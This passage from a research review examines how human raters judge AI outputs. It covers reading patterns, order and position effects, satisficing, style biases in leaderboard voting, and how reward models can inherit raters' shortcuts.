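The experiment gives some support for grids but doesn't prove that they remove position effects. Each condition had only 20 students, so the study could have missed a small effect. Kammerer and Gerjets also analyzed the list and the grid separately and didn't directly test whether the effect differed between them. They expect the benefit to shrink if people know that the grid runs from best to worst, and they think people might favor the upper rows of a much larger grid.

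Students could see all nine snippets in this grid, but in a grid of four 1,500-word AI outputs, a quarter of the screen would show only a small part of each one. That layout might stop raters from treating the order as a ranking, but they would still have to scroll through every panel.

### What carries over to raters

Searchers usually need only one good link, so it often makes sense for them to leave the rest unread. They also have reason to trust the order, because search engines are designed to put the best results first. Raters, however, have to judge every output, and careful researchers show them the outputs in random order without naming the systems. If raters know the order is random, the part of the position effect that comes from trust should mostly disappear.

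The part that comes from effort could well remain or grow. Students in the first search experiment chose a link in under eight seconds, and scrolling past the sixth result would have taken only a few more. A rater who starts on the fourth of four 1,500-word outputs has at least six more minutes of reading ahead. Raters also have to scroll much sooner. The students could see five or six results without scrolling, but a rater sees only the opening paragraphs of each long output.

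Where a passage appears within an output may therefore affect whether it gets read more than the order of the outputs does. A rater could open all four outputs, as InstructGPT's labelers had to do before ranking them, and still read only the beginning of each. The search experiments can't test this, because snippets are too short for readers to neglect the second half.

### How people read a pair of AI responses

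de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded which parts of AI responses people read before choosing between them. They recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for hiring research participants, and collected three verdicts on each of 1,000 pairs. Their dataset is called PreferRead. The screen showed a request with two responses below it, in random left-right order. All of the text was blurred, and participants moved the mouse over it to make it readable. This showed which words they had uncovered and for how long, which is more exact than most eye trackers manage.

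The texts were short, averaging 356 words for a request and its two responses together, and 130 to 142 words for each response. The researchers left out the longest tenth of the items to spare participants extremely long texts. They told participants to read both responses carefully but paid them a flat $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, so careful reading earned them nothing extra.

Many participants nevertheless decided before they had finished reading. They rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in responses they went on to reject. On average, they skipped 21.7 words in the rejected response and 15.6 in the chosen one, even though chosen responses were slightly longer.

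By a stricter measure, in which a word counted only if the mouse stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds, participants covered about 55% of the words in the responses. They didn't necessarily ignore the other 45%, because readers normally pass over short words such as "a" and "the". But short words occur throughout a response, so they can't explain why participants skipped more near the end.

De Langis and colleagues suspect that people recognize a weaker response early and then stop reading it. But people might also lose patience with a response and reject it because they missed a strong ending. The researchers didn't vary the quality of the endings, so their data can't distinguish between the two explanations. An experiment could do so by placing the same serious error near the beginning of some responses and near the end of others.

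How much participants skipped had no clear relationship with whether they agreed. Pairs who gave the same verdict had covered 58% of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had covered 57%. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm quality. But agreement is a poor test of that, because two people who both skip the last paragraph can agree while missing the same mistake. The researchers also warn that skipping could cause people to overlook relevant information, and suggest asking questions about the later parts of each response.

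Stopping early could matter more with long outputs. The last fifth of a 140-word response is 28 words, often little more than a closing remark. In a 5,000-word report it is 1,000 words and may contain the limitations, the cost estimate or the final steps of an argument. PreferRead doesn't show whether people stop after a certain share of a text, after a certain number of words or once they feel sure. These possibilities imply very different stopping points in a long report.

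### Returning to a response

In 54% of trials, participants returned to the request or a response for at least a second after leaving it. They reread the response they chose in 38% of trials, the one they rejected in 25% and the request in 26%. Among participants who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting, which means that people tended to confirm the strengths of their favorite more than the weaknesses of its rival.

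The low figure for the request also matters for long outputs. Requests here averaged 84 words, and a person can probably remember what a request of that length asked for. A rater checking four reports against several conditions has more reason to reread the request, and if they don't, they may judge the later reports against an incomplete memory of the task.

Rereading was more common when participants agreed. When they disagreed, they more often moved repeatedly between the two responses, and they read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. One reasonable explanation is that readers return once to check a judgment but go back and forth when the choice is close. If so, long reading times don't prove that a verdict is reliable, because some of the slowest readers may have had the hardest pairs.

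Overall agreement was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.25. Participants gave the same verdict 59% of the time, compared with 63% reported for the original dataset, so the blurred text may not have made people much less consistent than usual.

Participants showed no preference for the left or right response. With nearly 3,000 verdicts, the experiment was large enough to detect a lean of a few percentage points, so this null result is more informative than the one from the grid. It fits the idea that position has less influence when people know they must judge everything and have no reason to trust the order. However, it applies only to two short responses side by side, where neither was further from the request or came after 20 minutes of reading.

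Mouse tracking also changes how people read. Raters can't glance over a blurred page to find a heading or compare two tables, as they normally would with long reports. In a pilot study, several participants complained that the method slowed them down. The extra effort could have made them skip more text, although some participants said that uncovering the text a little at a time helped them focus.

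### Eye movements and AI responses

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eye movements of 24 participants, all with at least a master's degree. The researchers chose 360 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had written and ranked, and two responses of clearly different quality to each. The responses averaged 58 words. Participants saw and rated the two responses one at a time, then chose between them. The experiment therefore shows how people read a response they are about to judge, but gives little evidence of how they divide attention between responses on the same screen.

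Participants' eyes passed over about half of the words without stopping. That is close to the result in PreferRead, even though the texts in this study were much shorter and weren't blurred. This suggests that the mouse wasn't the main cause of the low coverage in PreferRead.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also found that people spent more time per word on rejected responses and fixated on them more often, though the differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. This is compatible with the finding that PreferRead's participants skipped more of the responses they rejected, because a person can puzzle over a clumsy sentence and then give up on the rest.

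The two papers also use "rejected" differently. In PreferRead, it means the response that the reader turned down. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept the labels from the original OpenAssistant rankings, which matched their participants' own choices only 58% of the time, when chance would be 50%. Many of the "rejected" responses were therefore ones that the participant preferred. The result may mean that people read weaker writing more slowly, but it is weak evidence of how they read an output they are about to reject.

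Readers don't necessarily approve of what they read closely. In an example from De Langis and colleagues, a participant comparing two answers about flavorings for beef patties lingered on one answer's odd claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, then chose that answer as the more helpful.

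## How order changes the verdict

A rater who reads every output in full may still reach a different verdict if the outputs come in a different order. A primacy effect is an advantage for the first item, and a recency effect is an advantage for the last. To measure either one, researchers have to separate position from quality. The cleanest way is to have people judge several copies of the same thing.

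### Identical wines

In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) used wine to test whether order affects choice. They told 142 students and local residents in Ontario that they would taste different wines made from one variety of grape. In fact, each person got two, three, four or five glasses of the same wine, with about 25 seconds to taste each, and then named a favorite. If position made no difference, people would choose each glass equally often.

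About 70% of the people who tasted two glasses preferred the first. The first glass also did better than the second and third in every longer sequence. With four or five glasses, the last one did better than the two or three before it, but only among people who knew more about wine. The groups were small (33 people tasted four glasses, and 19 of them counted as knowledgeable), so the exact percentages are uncertain.

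Mantonakis and colleagues suggest that tasters keep a current favorite and compare each new glass with it. Suppose the favorite wins each comparison 70% of the time. The first of four glasses then has to survive three comparisons, which gives it a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The fourth has to win only one, which gives it 30%. The second has to win one and survive two, which gives it 15%. The same calculation for each length gives:

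| Glasses tasted | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 70% | 30% | | | |
| Three | 49% | 21% | 30% | | |
| Four | 34% | 15% | 21% | 30% | |
| Five | 24% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 30% |

In this model, primacy occurs because tasters are reluctant to give up a favorite, and recency occurs because later wines face fewer rivals. The researchers got an almost perfect fit by also assuming that later favorites are harder to beat. The fit is weak support for the model because they chose its numbers to match results from a few dozen people per group. They speculate that less knowledgeable tasters showed no recency because the comparisons overwhelmed them as the number of wines to remember grew.

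Raters who rank outputs have to make the same kind of comparison as raters who pick the best one, and they also have to order the rest. An output's position probably affects their rankings less when one output is clearly better. It could have a large effect when two outputs are close in quality, as they often are when one model wrote both.

### Judged contests

Order effects also appear outside the laboratory, but they don't always favor the same position. *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues) analyzed records of 136 tastings, each with seven whiskies. People gave the last whisky the highest ratings and voted for it more often. The whiskies differed from one another, so this is weaker evidence about position than the wine experiment.

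Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, studied contests with juries, including the Eurovision Song Contest. According to a newspaper report quoted by Dean in *Important Eurovision research*, the last act had a 13% chance of winning between 1957 and 2003, while the first had a 6% chance. If those are simple counts from 47 contests, about six winners performed last and three performed first, so much of the gap could be due to luck. Scores for all the performers are more informative than counts of winners. *Order effects in the results of song contests* (2017) describes two earlier studies, one of Eurovision and one of a classical music competition, in which organizers drew the order at random. In both, later performers generally received higher scores.

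Discover's *And the Last Shall Be First* reports that Bruine de Bruin found an advantage for later competitors even in contests where judges scored each one straight away. Better memory of the last act is an obvious explanation only when judges score everyone at the end. In 2003, Bruine de Bruin and Gideon Keren had proposed instead that judges compare each newcomer with earlier competitors and give extra weight to features that only the newcomer has. The newcomer gains if those features are attractive and loses if they are faults. By this account, a rater who is looking for errors might favor earlier outputs.

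Small advantages from order can also build up. In international figure skating, the order of the first round is random, but skaters with better first-round scores perform later in the second. Skaters who drew a late place in the first round received better scores in both rounds. However, contests are imperfect evidence about raters because a performer who goes last may actually perform better, whereas a finished text stays the same.

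Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) offer another explanation in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*. Judges avoid extreme scores until they have learned how their scale fits the performances. Going early therefore hurts good performers and helps bad ones. Gymnastics coaches seem to know this, since they put their best performer last. The explanation applies most directly to marks, such as the scores from 1 to 7 that InstructGPT's labelers gave before ranking. A labeler might give an excellent first output a 5 to leave room for something better, then give a slightly worse fourth output a 6. The final ranking could correct this, but only if the labeler doesn't rely on the marks.

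The opposite bias appears in the contest most like listwise ranking, the technical challenge on *The Great British Bake Off*. Its expert judges taste every contestant's version of the same dish without knowing who made it, then rank them all. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, found that judges on this show and other English-language versions of it favored the first dish they tasted. However, taste may dull after several dishes in a way that has no equivalent in reading.

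Because the direction of the order effect varies, a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the first or last output's score. The developer would have to measure the effect for the particular task and raters.

### Neighboring texts

The previous output can also affect how a reader judges the next one. In a contrast effect, a text seems better after a poor one and worse after a good one, because the previous text sets the standard. In an assimilation effect, the reader's judgment of a text moves towards their judgment of the previous one. The reader may start from the earlier judgment and adjust too little, or may look for similarities between the texts.

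Research on essay marking has found both contrast and assimilation. In 1982, John Daly and Fran Dickson-Markman reported that an essay of average quality received better marks after a series of poor essays than after a series of good ones. They had arranged the sequences to make the difference in quality obvious. In 2017, Zhao and colleagues analyzed marks from a large Chinese examination held in 2011 and found assimilation, where marks move toward those of the preceding essays. More experienced markers showed less of it. The examination is closer to ordinary working conditions, but its evidence is statistical, and neighboring essays can receive similar marks for other reasons.

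A generous rater gives every answer a high score, which looks like assimilation even if none of the answers influenced another. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed ratings from PRISM, a project in which people scored up to four AI answers on one screen. After adjusting for each model's usual scores, they found a correlation of 0.14 between the ratings of answers from unrelated models, which they attribute to the answers sharing a request and a rater.

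For a ranking, contrast matters most when equally good outputs follow outputs of different quality. Suppose a rater reads a poor output, a decent one, an excellent one and then another equally decent one. Contrast would make the first decent output look better and the second look worse, so the rater might rank them second and third instead of tying them. Assimilation would have the opposite effect.

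### Adding another option

A rater's choice between two outputs can also depend on what else is in the set. Suppose output A is accurate but hard to read, while B is clear but contains a few errors. Output C is as clear as B but has more errors. Nobody should prefer C to B, so adding C shouldn't change how people choose between A and B. Under Luce's choice axiom, which the usual statistics of ranking rely on, the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is available.

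In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that an option like C can make B more popular, which is called the decoy effect or the attraction effect. A common explanation is that B being clearly better than C gives people a reason to choose B. Many demonstrations describe products with two numbers, such as a price and a quality score, which makes it easy to see that one option is worse.

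The effect is much less reliable with other kinds of options. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that it usually disappeared when people saw pictures or experienced the options for themselves. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn also had little success producing it with pictures and verbal descriptions. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect requires people to notice that the decoy is worse and to have no strong preference beforehand. Even if they are right, the effect would be hard to produce with long reports, because a rater would have to read closely to discover that one report is no better than another in any respect.

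The PRISM ratings suggest a different problem, which is that people may judge a model differently when a close relative of it is also on the screen. The answers averaged about 50 words, and the system drew the models at random from 21. Bakshi and colleagues tested whether a relative's presence made people more likely to prefer an outside model. The shift was clear for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1. When both were present, the odds of choosing an outside model over either rose by about half, with a 95% interval from an 8% rise to roughly a doubling. If people normally chose the outside model and Claude 2.0 equally often, adding Claude 2.1 would lead them to choose the outside model three times for every two times they chose Claude 2.0.

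A near-copy therefore took votes from the model it resembled, whereas a decoy would have helped that model. This can happen without anyone changing their mind, because if both Claude answers are good, they split the first places. A full ranking avoids much of this problem because it still records whether the rater preferred Claude 2.0 to the outside model, even if Claude 2.1 came first.

### Order effects in ratings of AI outputs

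Several studies have tested whether people favor one side when they compare two AI outputs, and most found little or no bias. PreferRead found none. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), researchers repeated 10% of the comparisons with the answers swapped, and the human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters preferred the second response slightly more often than the first (41.6% of tasks, compared with 36.5%). Raters tend to remember the later response better, which could explain the difference. But stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Raters had also scored each response separately for helpfulness, and the second response led by a similar margin. Without random assignment, the data aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

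*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) tested this more directly by showing 75 crowdworkers each of their pairs in both orders. The workers' verdicts followed position in 20% of pairs. People choosing at random would pick the first answer both times in about 25% of pairs, so some of the 20% may come from workers who were unsure and answered inconsistently. The same researchers had six people rank 13 short answers at a time but didn't measure whether the starting order affected those rankings.

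No published study appears to have measured order effects among people who rank three or more AI outputs. The nearest result is from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), in which people answering difficult science questions picked the first of four options 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on other quizzes that randomized the options. But the first option was always correct on the science questions, so people may have picked it because they knew the answer.

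Existing data might fill part of the gap. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings of up to four responses at a time, and the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) records which of four responses each person preferred. In the second dataset, one model wrote all four responses in a single pass, so the fourth may differ from the first for reasons unrelated to how people read them. Both datasets consist of chat responses, so neither could show how order affects judgments of long reports.

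Position bias in human raters is hard to test directly because raters who see the same pair again in reverse order might remember their first verdict. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, left out the test for this reason and invites others to solve the problem. One solution is to show each rater a set only once and vary the order between raters. This needs more raters, which becomes expensive when each ranking takes an hour or more.

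### What random order achieves

Researchers usually deal with order effects by randomizing the order for each rater. Suppose outputs A, B, C and D deserve scores of 7, 6.5, 5 and 3.5, and whichever one comes first gains an extra point. If every rater sees B first, B scores 7.5 and beats A. Adding more raters doesn't help, because they all make the same mistake.

With random order, each output comes first for about a quarter of the raters. The raters who see B first still rank it above A, but the other three-quarters rank all four outputs correctly. A's average rank is 1.25 and B's is 1.75, so the combined ranking is right. Each output gains a quarter of a point on average, so the gaps between their average scores don't change.

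Each rater still has a 25% chance of putting A and B in the wrong order. A majority vote of three raters would get the pair wrong about 16% of the time, and a majority of five about 10%. If developers collect only one ranking per request, they have nothing to average it with. A reward model trained on many such rankings would predict that raters prefer outputs like A only 75% of the time, although every rater would prefer A without the position effect. Bruine de Bruin notes that randomizing gives candidates an equal chance of a good position but doesn't reduce the order effect.

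*Copilot Arena* (2025) randomizes which of two code suggestions appears on top, so neither model gains an overall advantage from its position. Users can still vote carelessly. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) used these records but kept only votes for the second suggestion, because some users might have accepted the first without really looking at the other.

Researchers can also balance the orders deliberately, for example by showing four raters the outputs in the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each output then appears once in every position and comes immediately after each of the others exactly once. This spreads primacy, recency, contrast and assimilation effects evenly across the outputs, and it prevents chance imbalances such as B coming first for three of the four raters.

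Neither method works fully if position affects some outputs more than others. A rater who is tired by the fourth output might skim a 9,000-word report but still read a 1,500-word one properly. Over many random orders, the two reports would come fourth equally often, but the longer one would lose more from being read fourth.

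## Stopping early and judging by surface features

Even a rater who isn't tired may give the fourth output less attention than the first. After reading one good answer, the rater may decide the others aren't worth the time, or judge them by features that take seconds to check, such as length and layout. Economists and psychologists have studied both shortcuts, mostly with options much smaller than an AI output.

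### Satisficing

Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that people compare all their options and choose the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that people lack the knowledge and computing power to do this, and described a simpler procedure that he later named satisficing. A person examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets a threshold. In Simon's example, a homeowner who considers $15,000 acceptable sells to the first buyer who offers at least that much, although a later buyer might have paid $25,000.

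Simon expected people's threshold for an acceptable option to rise when they find good options easily and to fall when they struggle to find any. When options have several qualities, a person can set a minimum for each. Someone comparing jobs can insist on an adequate salary and a tolerable climate without working out how much extra pay would make up for bad weather. Similarly, a rater can set minimums for accuracy and readability without weighing one against the other. But if three of four outputs pass every minimum, the rater still has no ranking of those three.

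Satisficing is hard to detect from choices alone. Someone who picks the second of ten options may have stopped there, or may have examined all ten and liked the second best.

### An experiment with sums of money

Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing* (2011), got around this problem by using options with a known value. They offered New York University students amounts of money written as sums in words, so "seven plus three minus two" would be worth $8. Everyone prefers more money, so a student who chose less than the largest amount had made a mistake. Each screen listed 10, 20 or 40 sums, each with either three or seven operations. This design separates the effect of the number of options from the effect of how hard each one is to evaluate.

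In the ordinary version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit, and the researchers paid them for their final choices in two rounds drawn at random. In another version, 76 students had two minutes per screen and could change their selection whenever they liked. The researchers paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment, which gave them a reason to keep their best find so far selected, so their clicks showed how the search progressed.

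| Options | Operations in each sum | Missed the best option (final choice paid) | Missed the best option (random moment paid) | Stopping threshold (final choice paid) | Stopping threshold (random moment paid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 11% | $10.05 | $10.17 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | 26% | $11.73 | $11.22 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | 38% | $16.38 | $15.15 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | 47% | $8.41 | $6.34 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | 59% | $8.39 | $8.92 |
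| 40 | 7 | 65% | 81% | $10.39 | $10.07 |

When students were paid for their final choices, the failure rate was 7% on screens of 10 short sums. It rose to 24% with 10 longer sums, 29% with 40 short sums, and 65% with 40 longer sums. Students paid this way gave up an average of $3.12 per round, or 17% of what they could have earned.

The thresholds are the researchers' estimates of the value at which students tended to stop. Students settled for less when the sums were long. They generally held out for more when there were more options, but their thresholds didn't rise enough to make up for the better options they could have found. In the version that recorded the search, the thresholds matched students' decisions to stop or continue about 86% of the time for short sums and 78% for long ones, compared with 50% if students had stopped at random.

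Caplin and colleagues also found evidence against two other explanations. The first was that students searched for a fixed time and then took the best sum they had found. In fact, students whose first selection was valuable stopped quickly, while those who kept finding poor sums went on for much longer. The second was that students worked out every sum but made arithmetic mistakes. To explain the choices among 40 short sums this way, the typical error would have to be about $3.54, when the average sum was worth only $4. Even errors that large would make students miss the best option only 25% of the time, compared with the actual 38%, and would make them switch to worse sums far more often than they did. In about 90% of rounds, students never switched to a lower amount.

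Raters usually see four to nine outputs, fewer than the smallest set in this experiment, but each output is much harder to evaluate than a sum with seven operations. The rows for long sums are therefore more relevant, and they show frequent failures with only 10 options. Raters also don't get a definite value when they finish reading an output, as a student does after finishing a sum, so they can read to the end and still misjudge it. They probably both stop early and make the kind of evaluation error that the experiment ruled out as the main cause of the students' failures.

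### Which good options people missed

In the version that recorded the search, about half of the students worked from the top of the screen to the bottom. The further down the best sum was, the less often they found it. Its position made no significant difference for the other students.

Some students seem to have skipped sums on the way down. A student who evaluates every sum in order should select the tenth only if it is worth at least as much as each of the nine above it. This held in about 92% of cases with short sums but only about 58% with long ones. A rater who scrolls past every output in order may likewise have read only some of them.

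In a further experiment, each screen showed 20 sums of varying length, from one to nine operations. The researchers told the 21 students that a sum's length had nothing to do with its value or its place on the screen. Fourteen students tended to work from top to bottom, 11 tended to start with the simplest sums, and eight of these did both. Caplin and Dean (2010) report in *Enhanced Choice Experiments* that students who worked downwards tended to miss a good short sum at the end of the list, while those who started with simple sums tended to miss a good long one, even near the top.

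Randomizing the order of outputs spreads the errors from stopping early evenly across them, but does nothing about the errors from judging by surface features. If raters put off reading dense technical reports because they look difficult, those reports are at a disadvantage in any order.

### Dropping options for a single fault

People can also save effort by checking fewer features of each option. In 1976, the psychologist John Payne found that people choosing between two apartments tended to compare them fully, letting a low rent make up for a long commute. When there were more apartments, people eliminated many for a single fault. *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior*, a study of bank loan officers, describes the same pattern and notes that most of the evidence for it comes from studies of consumer purchases.

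A rater with six reports might first drop those without a cost table, then those missing a requested heading. This is quick, but the rater would drop even the report with the best analysis in the first step if it had no table, because its other strengths can't make up for the omission.

Elimination also works badly for ranking. In a later review, *Contingent Decision Behavior*, Payne (1982) imagines someone who picks a winner by elimination and then learns that it is no longer available. The person may have to start again, because elimination doesn't necessarily show which option was next best. A rater ranking six reports has to find the next best one five times. Ranking the reports by the order in which they were eliminated would reflect which fault the rater happened to check first.

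Payne describes two views of why people change their methods as a task grows. In one, they weigh the effort of a method against the chance of a mistake, and may care more about saving effort. In the other, which Payne associates with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the way a problem looks affects their choice without their noticing. Paying raters more should reduce the shortcuts they take to save effort, but it would do less about effects they are unaware of.

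The experiment with sums gives some support to the effort view. Caplin and colleagues ran another version with a two-minute limit and payment for the final choice. Averaged across the six conditions, students missed the best option 34% of the time with no limit, 40% with the limit and 44% when they were paid for the option they had selected at a random moment. In that last version, students who found a better option late were less likely to be paid for it, so they had less reason to keep looking. But the versions used different students, and the gap between the last two is only four points.

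### Satisficing in surveys

Survey respondents resemble raters more than shoppers do, because they give opinions on someone else's behalf and often gain nothing by being careful. The psychologist Jon Krosnick applied satisficing to surveys in 1991. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) distinguishes two degrees of it. In weak satisficing, people still consider the question and form a judgment, but less thoroughly, and may take the first reasonable answer. In strong satisficing, they form no judgment and pick an answer that looks easy to defend, or any answer.

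When people read a list of answers, weak satisficing should lead them to favor those near the top. They may stop at one that seems reasonable, or read on but think less about later answers because their minds are already full of thoughts about earlier ones. People also tend to look for reasons to accept whatever they are considering, and most answers in a well-designed survey have some merit. Krosnick reports that when studies of written lists found an order effect, it always favored early answers. With spoken lists, the effect mostly favored late answers, which people had just heard.

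Roberts, in *Satisficing in Surveys*, gives Krosnick's account of the causes as a formula, in which a1, a2 and a3 are weights:

likelihood of satisficing = (a1 × task difficulty) / (a2 × ability × a3 × motivation)

Because the formula divides by motivation, halving motivation has the same effect as doubling the difficulty. Added difficulty also raises the result more when motivation is low. If the weights and ability are all 1, increasing difficulty from 2 to 4 raises the result from 1 to 2 when motivation is 2, but from 2 to 4 when motivation is 1. Longer outputs should therefore do the most harm among raters who already have little reason to read carefully.

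The evidence for the formula is mixed. The review covers 141 articles from 1987 to 2015. Of the 78 that examined task difficulty, 58 found that it affected answer quality. Sixty-four articles examined more than one of the three causes, so they could have tested whether the causes multiply each other's effects, but only half reported such an interaction.

Results also depend on the type of shortcut. Of 33 articles on the order of answers, 22 found effects that fit the theory and six found effects that contradict it. Another 37 studied people who give many items the same score, as a rater might by marking every report 7 out of 10. Of these, 15 fit the theory and 12 contradict it. Roberts adds that researchers who find no effect usually conclude that nobody was satisficing, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

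### Features that stand in for reading

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) lists fluency, length, format and confidence as features that raters can judge quickly while missing problems that take real thought to find. These features can indicate quality, since a longer report often covers more and a well-organized one may come from a more careful process. But a model can produce headings and a confident tone whether or not the content is right.

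Xing doesn't measure how strongly each feature sways people. In 2023, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo tested the effect of tone directly. They varied how assertive AI outputs sounded and found that assertiveness distorted raters' judgments of how many factual errors the outputs contained.

Arena's style correction adds the differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the Bradley–Terry model, and estimates how much each affects the vote. When Arena's researchers introduced the correction in 2024, length had a much larger effect than any formatting feature.

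Suppose one model's answers are twice as long as another's and win 60% of votes. If answers twice as long win 60% of votes across the whole leaderboard, the length correction attributes the lead to length and rates the two models equally. Users might prefer longer answers because they contain more useful information, or because they look thorough. These two effects can't be separated using votes alone, so the correction removes both and can underrate a model whose long answers really are better.

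### How a reward model learns a shortcut

Xing gives a mathematical account of why votes can't settle such questions. It draws on rational inattention, a theory in economics that treats attention as something people spend where they expect it to pay off. For a pair of outputs, Xing writes:

log odds of choosing the first output = default + attention × true difference in quality

The true difference is the one a rater would find after considering everything relevant. Attention, which is zero or higher, determines how much that difference affects the verdict. The default is everything that influences the choice regardless of quality, such as position or a preference for long answers.

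Suppose there is no default. If two outputs differ in quality by 0.2 and attention is 1, the log odds are 0.2, so raters choose the better output 55% of the time. If two others differ by 2 but attention is only 0.1, the log odds and the percentage are the same. The first pair is hard to judge because the outputs are close in quality, and the second because the difference is hidden, perhaps in a mistaken assumption on page nine. A standard reward model gives both pairs the same small gap in score.

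Suppose the worse output in the second pair is longer, and that its length adds a default of 0.5 in its favor. The log odds for the better output fall to −0.3, and raters choose it only 43% of the time. With full attention, the log odds would be 1.5, and raters would choose it 82% of the time even with the same preference for length. A shortcut like this therefore reduces accuracy most when raters read little of the outputs.

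A reward model can learn this preference undetected. If raters pay equal attention to every pair and give each output a fixed bonus for its length, the Bradley–Terry model fits their verdicts perfectly, and each score equals the output's quality, scaled by attention, plus its bonus. A developer who checks how well the reward model predicts raters' choices would find nothing wrong, and training would push the original model towards longer answers.

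Uneven attention can cause a different error, even with no default. In Xing's example, output A is better than B, and B is better than C. Suppose raters compare each pair 100 times. They prefer A to B 60 times, A to C 60 times and B to C 88 times, perhaps because B and C have the same layout, which makes C's mistake easier to notice. The majority is right about every pair, but A wins 120 of its 200 comparisons and B wins 128. Bradley–Terry ranks outputs by their total wins when every pair appears equally often, so it puts B first.

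No set of scores can reproduce those votes. In log odds, A leads B by about 0.4 and B leads C by about 2, so A should lead C by about 2.4, but its actual lead is 0.4. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 public Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. The inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where only chance produced them. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.008), but the result was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

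This is modest evidence for the theory. As Xing points out, the votes combine many users and requests, and people with different tastes can produce the same inconsistencies even if they read everything carefully. The misfit was also small, so Bradley–Terry scores still described most of the voting well.

When a difference is already hard to see, halving raters' attention roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to tell which output is better. If a default preference outweighs the part of the difference that raters notice, as in the example of the longer output, extra votes only make the wrong answer look more certain.

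Xing suggests recording how long each decision takes. In an older experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices between pairs of bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so their speed gave some indication of how evenly matched the bars were. Times would be harder to interpret for long reports, because a fast verdict could mean that the difference was obvious or that the person hardly read them. A developer could at least compare the time with the number of words.

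### When stopping early makes sense

Stopping early can be sensible. If examining another option takes effort, a person should stop once the likely improvement is worth less than that effort. Caplin and colleagues show that the best strategy in the ordinary version of their task is a fixed threshold, which is Simon's procedure. The threshold should fall when sums are harder to work out, as it generally did. It shouldn't depend on the number of sums, because the expected gain from examining one more is the same whether 5 or 35 remain.

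Students' thresholds did, however, depend on the number of sums on the screen. The threshold was $10.05 on screens of 10 short sums and $16.38 on screens of 40. Given the distribution of prizes, working out one more sum is worth about 32 cents on average to a student who already holds the lower amount, and about 7 cents to one who holds the higher amount. Students therefore behaved as if the same arithmetic cost them more than four times as much on the smaller screen. Caplin and colleagues suggest that students may have been following a habit of setting higher thresholds for larger selections, learned in everyday life, where looking through a large selection teaches people what is available. That habit suits raters, because they don't know beforehand how good the outputs for a request will be.

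A rater paid per task may sensibly stop reading long before the developer would want them to. Reading further takes up the rater's time, but most of the harm from a wrong verdict falls on the developer.

The harm from stopping early depends on what the rater has to produce and how easy the faults are to see. Suppose a rater has to pick one usable output from four, each output has an 80% chance of being sound, and failures are obvious, such as code that doesn't run. A rater who stops at the first sound output succeeds unless all four are bad, which is 99.8% of the time. Reading all four gives the same success rate, but a rater who stops early examines only 1.25 outputs on average. If the order is random, the verdicts are also fairly safe for training, because sound outputs are equally likely to be chosen over each other and failed ones aren't chosen over sound ones.

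If the failures are hidden and the rater accepts the first output that looks fine, the success rate drops to 80%, the same as picking at random. Skimming the other three wouldn't help, because they look fine too. The rater would have to check each output properly before accepting it, but could still stop at the first sound one.

Stopping early is a bigger problem when the rater must rank all the outputs. A rater who checks the first of four outputs thoroughly, finds it sound and stops has no basis for ordering the other three. If the longest of those three contains a hidden error, a rater who goes by length will put it second, above two sound outputs, and the reward model will then train on two wrong comparisons.

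## Tiredness over a session

A rater who reads carefully in the morning may take more shortcuts by the afternoon. People usually call this fatigue, a word that covers several different changes. When vigilance falls, a rater who is still trying becomes worse at noticing things, especially rare ones. When motivation falls, the rater could still do the work well but makes less effort. When the rater's standard drifts, equally careful reading leads to stricter or more lenient verdicts.

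| | Speed | Verdicts | If the rater judges the same output again later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling vigilance | Steady or slower | More missed errors | The rater overlooks faults they caught the first time |
| Falling motivation | Faster | More ties and more reliance on defaults, such as the longest output | The two verdicts agree less often |
| Drift | Little change | Marks rise or fall across the board | The mark moves in the same direction as other marks |

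Speed alone is a poor measure of tiredness because practice also makes people faster. Repeating some outputs, or including outputs with known errors, would help distinguish tiredness from practice, but most studies of tiredness record only how verdicts change over time.

### Grades by position in the marking queue

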